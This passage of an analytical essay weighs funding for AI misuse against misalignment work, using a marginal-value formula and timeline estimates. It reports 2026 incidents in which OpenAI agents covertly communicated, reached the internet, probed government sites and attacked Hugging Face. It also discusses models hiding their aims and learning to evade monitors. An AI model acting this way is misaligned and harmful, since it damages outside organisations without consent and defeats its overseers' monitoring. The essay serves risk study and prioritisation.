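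The argument does not count against research that has little effect on how often small failures occur, such as ambitious alignment theory or ways to verify a treaty. A stronger version is that preventing small failures may even do slight harm, because a series of larger ones might persuade governments to act. The argument applies only until AI systems can take over, because after that a failure might be the takeover itself.

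OpenAI accepted costly delays after July, and in September it called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Britain set aside £40 million for incidents involving rogue agents, and California went to court. President Donald Trump was less moved. After OpenAI's second pause, he said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026).

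However, the smallest warnings had little effect. A team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this behavior was. They had the affected software repaired, and the agents were communicating again within days. OpenAI began stopping the tests only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, when an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. Someone who relies on warnings to raise safety spending may therefore have to hope for incidents that cause harm.

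Companies can also learn from failures that never become public and involve no attack on an outsider. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a long-running model. The company paused access, built tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Anthropic likewise discarded three days of training in response to something its own staff had noticed.

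This is the best answer to the argument because it separates preventing harm from hiding a warning. If OpenAI's monitors had been running in July, the company would have had its warning and Hugging Face would probably not have been harmed. Governments might never have heard about it, but reporting rules such as California's can help with that. The state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. If that is right, there were many warnings that outsiders could not act on, and publishing them would have raised concern without causing further damage.

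The harm also matters in itself, whatever people learn from it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and none of them agreed to this so that others could learn. No one can control how large the next incident will be. Amodei fears a botnet within 6 to 12 months, involving a more capable swarm that behaves much as the July agents did.

Public worry is an imprecise guide to AI risk. When technical faults disrupted Microsoft, an airline and air traffic systems in November, the US homeland security secretary suggested that a superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed to ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

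A company that learns only from visible failures will also tend to fix only the ones that are easy to see. The July agents discussed their plans in reasoning that people could read. A model that concealed its aims well would cause few incidents, so a company that set its budget by incidents would give it the least attention. Training away obvious misconduct could also teach models to avoid the monitors, and Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid encouraging this.

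The argument is strongest against paying a large AI company to secure its tests against another attack like July's, since the company now has strong reason to do that itself. It is much weaker against research that finds concealed failures or explains how known ones arose. METR's inquiry, for example, did not cover how training had produced the agents' behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR had called for independent investigations of that question shortly before the inquiry began, and expected a full one to take weeks or months. The argument also applies to misuse, because a small AI-assisted crime can frighten companies into spending more. It therefore gives no general reason to favour work on one risk over the other.

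## Calculating a division of effort

The considerations so far pull in different directions, and a small calculation shows how much each could change the division of effort. All the numbers in it are made up for illustration. It gives the value of one more unit of work on a risk as:

marginal value = R × k ÷ (b + e)

R is the size of the risk, k is its tractability, b is the effort that others will make before the danger arrives, and e is the decision-maker's effort.

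Cotton-Barratt used this form for problems so poorly understood that estimates of the work they need could be wrong by several powers of ten. Each doubling of effort then adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so one more unit of effort is worth half as much when the total is twice as large.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder has 10 units of effort to divide. R × k is 0.6 for misuse and 1.0 for misalignment, and others will put 2 units into each. The best division is the one where another unit would be worth the same on either risk, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving some effort across. If misuse gets m units, misalignment gets 10 − m, and the two marginal values are equal when:

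0.6 ÷ (2 + m) = 1.0 ÷ (12 − m)

0.6 × (12 − m) = 2 + m

7.2 − 0.6m = 2 + m

m = 5.2 ÷ 1.6 = 3.25

So the funder should put 3.25 units into misuse and 6.75 into misalignment. A quicker way to get the same answer is to split everyone's combined 14 units between misuse and misalignment in the ratio 0.6 to 1.0. That gives misuse 5.25 units, of which others already supply 2, leaving 3.25 for the funder.

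Now suppose governments and companies raise their misuse effort from 2 units to 6. The total is then 18 units, of which misuse should receive 18 × 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 6.75, so the funder adds only 0.75. If others supplied 7.2 units or more, the funder should add nothing, however soon misuse was going to become dangerous. The funder's contribution therefore depends heavily on whether biosecurity and cyber defence count as work on AI misuse, which the British budget figures do not show.

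Next, suppose half of the misalignment work turns out to be premature because researchers chose the wrong problem or studied systems that nobody builds any more. The R × k for misalignment falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Misuse should now receive 18 × 0.6 ÷ 1.1 = 9.82 units, of which the funder supplies 3.82.

Suppose instead that the misalignment work is well aimed, but there is a 2% chance that misuse destroys humanity first. The misalignment work then has only a 98% chance of being useful, so its R × k falls to 0.98. Misuse should receive 18 × 0.6 ÷ 1.58 = 6.84 units, and the funder supplies 0.84 of them.

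| Case | R × k, misuse | R × k, misalignment | Others' misuse effort | Funder's misuse effort | Funder's misalignment effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2 | 3.25 | 6.75 |
| Others do more on misuse | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.75 | 9.25 |
| Others do more, and half of misalignment work is premature | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.82 | 6.18 |
| Others do more, and there is a 2% chance of an earlier catastrophe | 0.6 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.84 | 9.16 |

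Moderate errors in these figures would reduce what the funder achieves only slightly, because the value of another unit changes slowly near the best division. At the starting point, an even split would achieve about 98% of what the best division achieves. Putting everything into misalignment would achieve about 87%, and putting everything into misuse only about 52%.

The result is more sensitive to how fast returns diminish, and Cotton-Barratt warns that his conclusions depend a good deal on this assumption. If marginal value fell with the square root of total effort, misuse would get 1.7 units in the starting case instead of 3.25, because more effort could go to the larger risk before returns dropped. If it fell with the square of total effort, misuse would get 4.1.

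The division is also sensitive to R. If R × k were more than six times as large for misalignment as for misuse, the funder in the starting case should put all 10 units into misalignment. People who care mainly about human extinction can easily reach such a ratio, though those who count every death equally may not.

### When an earlier catastrophe matters

A 2% chance of an earlier catastrophe shifts less than a tenth of a unit of effort to misuse. A 10% chance would raise the funder's misuse effort to 1.2 units, and a 20% chance would raise it to 1.7. The chance would have to be about 43% to restore the original 3.25 units, and about 62% to justify an even split. The argument that humanity must survive misuse before it can face misalignment is therefore correct, but it is weak unless misuse is very likely to destroy humanity.

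The argument also works in the other direction. If humanity has to survive both dangers, the chance of doing so is:

chance of surviving both = (1 − misuse risk) × (1 − misalignment risk)

Preventing extinction from misuse achieves less if misalignment would have killed everyone a few years later. A 10% chance of that lowers R × k for misuse from 0.6 to 0.54. With the 2% discount on misalignment work as well, the funder supplies 0.39 units for misuse, less than before considering the order of the risks. Multiplication gives the same answer whichever risk comes first, but the order still matters to someone who values the years between the two dangers for their own sake.

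*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists ignoring such background risk among the errors that inflate estimates of the value of reducing a risk. *High risk, low reward* argues that the more total risk humanity faces, the less it may gain from reducing any of it. Someone who thinks both misuse and misalignment are very dangerous should therefore lower their estimates of the value of reducing each.

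### Spending by date

The division above gives totals, but the funder must still decide when to spend them. Suppose the 10 units arrive one per quarter over 30 months, misuse becomes dangerous after a year, and misalignment becomes dangerous at the end of the 30 months. In the starting case, the funder could spend everything on misuse for nearly ten months, then everything on misalignment for the remaining 20. Misuse would come first but get only about a third of the effort. Much of the disagreement over "misuse first" might disappear if people said whether they meant that misuse work should happen earlier or that it should get a larger share of the effort.

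This schedule works only if people can switch. A machine-learning engineer who builds monitoring systems could probably move from monitoring users to monitoring agents, but a virologist could not easily move to alignment theory. If retraining and hiring used up 1.5 units, the misalignment work would get 5.25 units instead of 6.75, and starting some of it earlier would have been better.

It also works only if the later research needs little serial time, as Soares's argument implies. If one line of alignment research takes two years, the funder could start it immediately with a few people and assign everyone else to misuse research.

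Work done now can also keep both options open. In his 2014 essay, Ord pointed out that money, influence and committed supporters lose less value than specific research if the chosen problem turns out to be the wrong one, because they can be redirected. A funder who suspects that half of today's alignment research is premature might therefore train people in skills useful against either risk, or save some of the money. Saving helps only if somebody can spend the money well later, and two years may be too short to build a research team.

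### Planning without a date

Nobody knows when either danger will arrive, so a funder cannot plan around a single date for each risk. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published by Forethought in January 2026, considers what follows if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given date is correct. A planner has to multiply that leverage by the probability that the date is correct.

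People often argue that early dates offer the most leverage because fewer others will have worked on the problem by then and the risk of AI takeover is higher. Forethought accepts both points but says that later dates leave time to learn which research matters and to enlarge the field. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by about two to six.

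The note also asks what preventing a takeover would be worth:

value of the work = fall in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

Its two authors each estimated the last term by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, having enough people with good values in charge, and avoiding later failures to reflect or bargain well. Both gave the highest value to 2035, which one put 29% above the value for 2027 and the other 54% above. A researcher who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore work on the 2027 case only if that would reduce the risk by at least roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points.

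Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. If AI comes soon, the field will be short of people who know what to do. Money will be less scarce, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years. Forethought therefore advises funders who want to prevent takeover to plan for dates nearer 2035. For work that would improve the future if no takeover occurs, such as preventing coups that use AI, it tentatively recommends planning for dates more than ten years away.

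The estimates deserve little weight. One author valued the 2027 future at 0.21 and the other at 0.044, and they write that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Much of the fall in value after 2035 comes from their view that China is more likely to lead in AI by then and that this would make concentrated power more likely. One author's four probabilities for 2045 also multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14, which seems to be an arithmetic error.

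Their figures are still useful for checking the worked example. For the 2027 case, they put the chance of a catastrophe such as war or a pandemic at 1.5% to 3%, close to the 2% above, but the chance of extreme concentration of power at 20% to 24%. If using AI to seize power counts as misuse, and if these events all came before misalignment became dangerous, the higher pair of estimates would reduce R × k for misalignment from 1.0 to about 0.74. The funder's misuse effort would rise from 0.75 units to about 2.1, and further if R for misuse included the danger of a coup. This overstates the effect, because the estimates cover about a century and assume that no AI takeover occurs. Even so, the division of effort depends more on whether "misuse" includes coups than on whether misuse comes first.

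In *Broad Timelines*, also from 2026, Ord argues that people should stop trying to settle on a date, because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range and most of them are very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI to advance quickly, gives a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. By that distribution, someone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

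Ord warns against using this uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever credible date is most convenient, or to wait until the evidence is clear, by which time only crude responses will remain. He wants governments to do more in case AI comes early. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be preparing too much for that case and neglecting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. He is not certain of this, because nobody can see all the work in progress.

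The formula can include Ord's view of long projects. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of its value. If all the misalignment work took that long, its R × k would fall from 1.0 to 0.8, and the funder facing 6 units of outside misuse effort would raise its own misuse effort from 0.75 to 1.7. If the work took until 2038, it would keep about half its value, and the funder's misuse effort would rise to 3.8, but misalignment work would still deserve most of the money.

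Ord and Forethought seem to give researchers opposite advice, but Forethought deliberately left out how likely each date is. On Ord's figures, transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years and about a 30% chance of arriving in the seven years after that. Work aimed at the earlier period would therefore need about 1.5 times the leverage to be worth as much. If the future is also worth 30% to 50% more when AI arrives later, the researcher would have to reduce takeover risk by about twice as much in the early case. An experienced person might manage that, but it is a stricter test than the one in Forethought's note. The comparison is rough because Ord and Forethought give dates for different milestones.

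Uncertainty about dates also affects b, the effort that others will have made. Suppose dangerous misalignment is equally likely to come soon, after others have done 2 units of work, or late, after they have done 20. The first extra unit is worth 1/2 × R × k in the early case and 1/20 × R × k in the late one, an average of 0.275 × R × k. Using the average of 11 units instead gives 1/11, or about 0.09 × R × k, which is about a third as much. Planning around the average date therefore undervalues misalignment work that would be ready early. The same is true of misuse work, though people disagree less about when misuse will become dangerous.

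### When work on one risk affects the other

The formula treats the two risks as separate, but work on one can increase or reduce the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung attribute the tension they see between alignment and misuse prevention to several specific techniques.

Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which also makes its answers more useful to someone planning an attack. Refusal training only partly offsets this. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. A developer can use it to make a model more honest, but anyone with the model's parameters can use it to make it less honest. A corrigible system lets people correct its goals, so whoever controls it can also give it worse ones.

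The danger depends heavily on access. Anyone who can use a model can try to jailbreak it. Training it further requires either its parameters or a service that allows such training, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore worry about developers, and governments that might coerce them, as well as ordinary users. Safeguards against users don't protect against a developer who wants to misuse the system.

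They don't think the conflict is inevitable. A system aligned with everyone's interests, not just its operator's, would in principle resist misuse. Robustness research makes a system's behaviour more stable without giving anyone a new way to direct it, and they consider control methods promising too. Many government measures should reduce both risks, such as slowing a race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release, or making companies liable for harm. They also propose research on ways to prevent an AI takeover that don't give people fine control over what a system does.

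The argument is plausible for the few techniques the paper examines, but the paper calls its conclusion speculative. The argument also needs adjusting for anyone deciding where to add effort, because companies already pay for training on human feedback. One more researcher there adds little danger beyond what would have come anyway. Methods for detecting a scheming model have less commercial support and also help a criminal much less. The alignment work that most needs outside money is therefore mostly not the work that raises misuse risk.

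Worry about misuse can also increase the risk of misalignment. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* describes how a company that trusts itself and mainly fears misuse has a reason to race to build a powerful defensive system before anyone less responsible does. Someone who thinks alignment is hard would consider that race one of the worst things the company could do. A safeguards researcher doesn't cause such a race, but a campaign that presents AI risk as mostly about bad people getting the technology first might encourage one.

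At the best division, another unit of protection is worth the same against either risk, so a planner can account for these effects by adding up what a project does for both. A training method that provides 1 unit of protection against misalignment but undoes 0.3 units of protection against misuse is worth 0.7 units. A monitor that provides 0.7 units against each is worth 1.4 units, and the funder should pay for it before any project that provides 1 unit against a single risk. Safeguards that also help with alignment, which came up in the 2025 exchange over Anthropic's hiring, deserve the same priority if the overlap is large enough.

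### What the formula omits

The formula leaves out differences in individual skill. At the best division, the two kinds of work are equally valuable for someone equally good at both. A person who is twice as productive on misuse should therefore work on misuse, even if the field should put most of its effort into misalignment. For most people choosing a job, relative skill will matter more than small changes in R or k.

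The formula also holds b fixed, so it ignores both crowding out and the extra money that others may spend after a frightening failure.

Some work has value only when it is finished. The formula treats each unit as adding a little value, but a half-built system for screening DNA orders may stop nobody, and a half-developed method for detecting scheming may give false confidence. A funder with 0.84 units for misuse would probably do better to complete one useful project, or to leave misuse to others, than to spread the money over several projects.

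The formula also leaves out learning. Early results can show that a problem is harder or easier than people thought, which changes k, and a planner should revisit the division when that happens. Work on classifiers can produce such results within months, while the first two years of a theoretical project may reveal very little. This is a reason to start several small alignment projects early, including some that will probably fail, since otherwise the funder will know no more about k when it is time to spend the rest of the budget.
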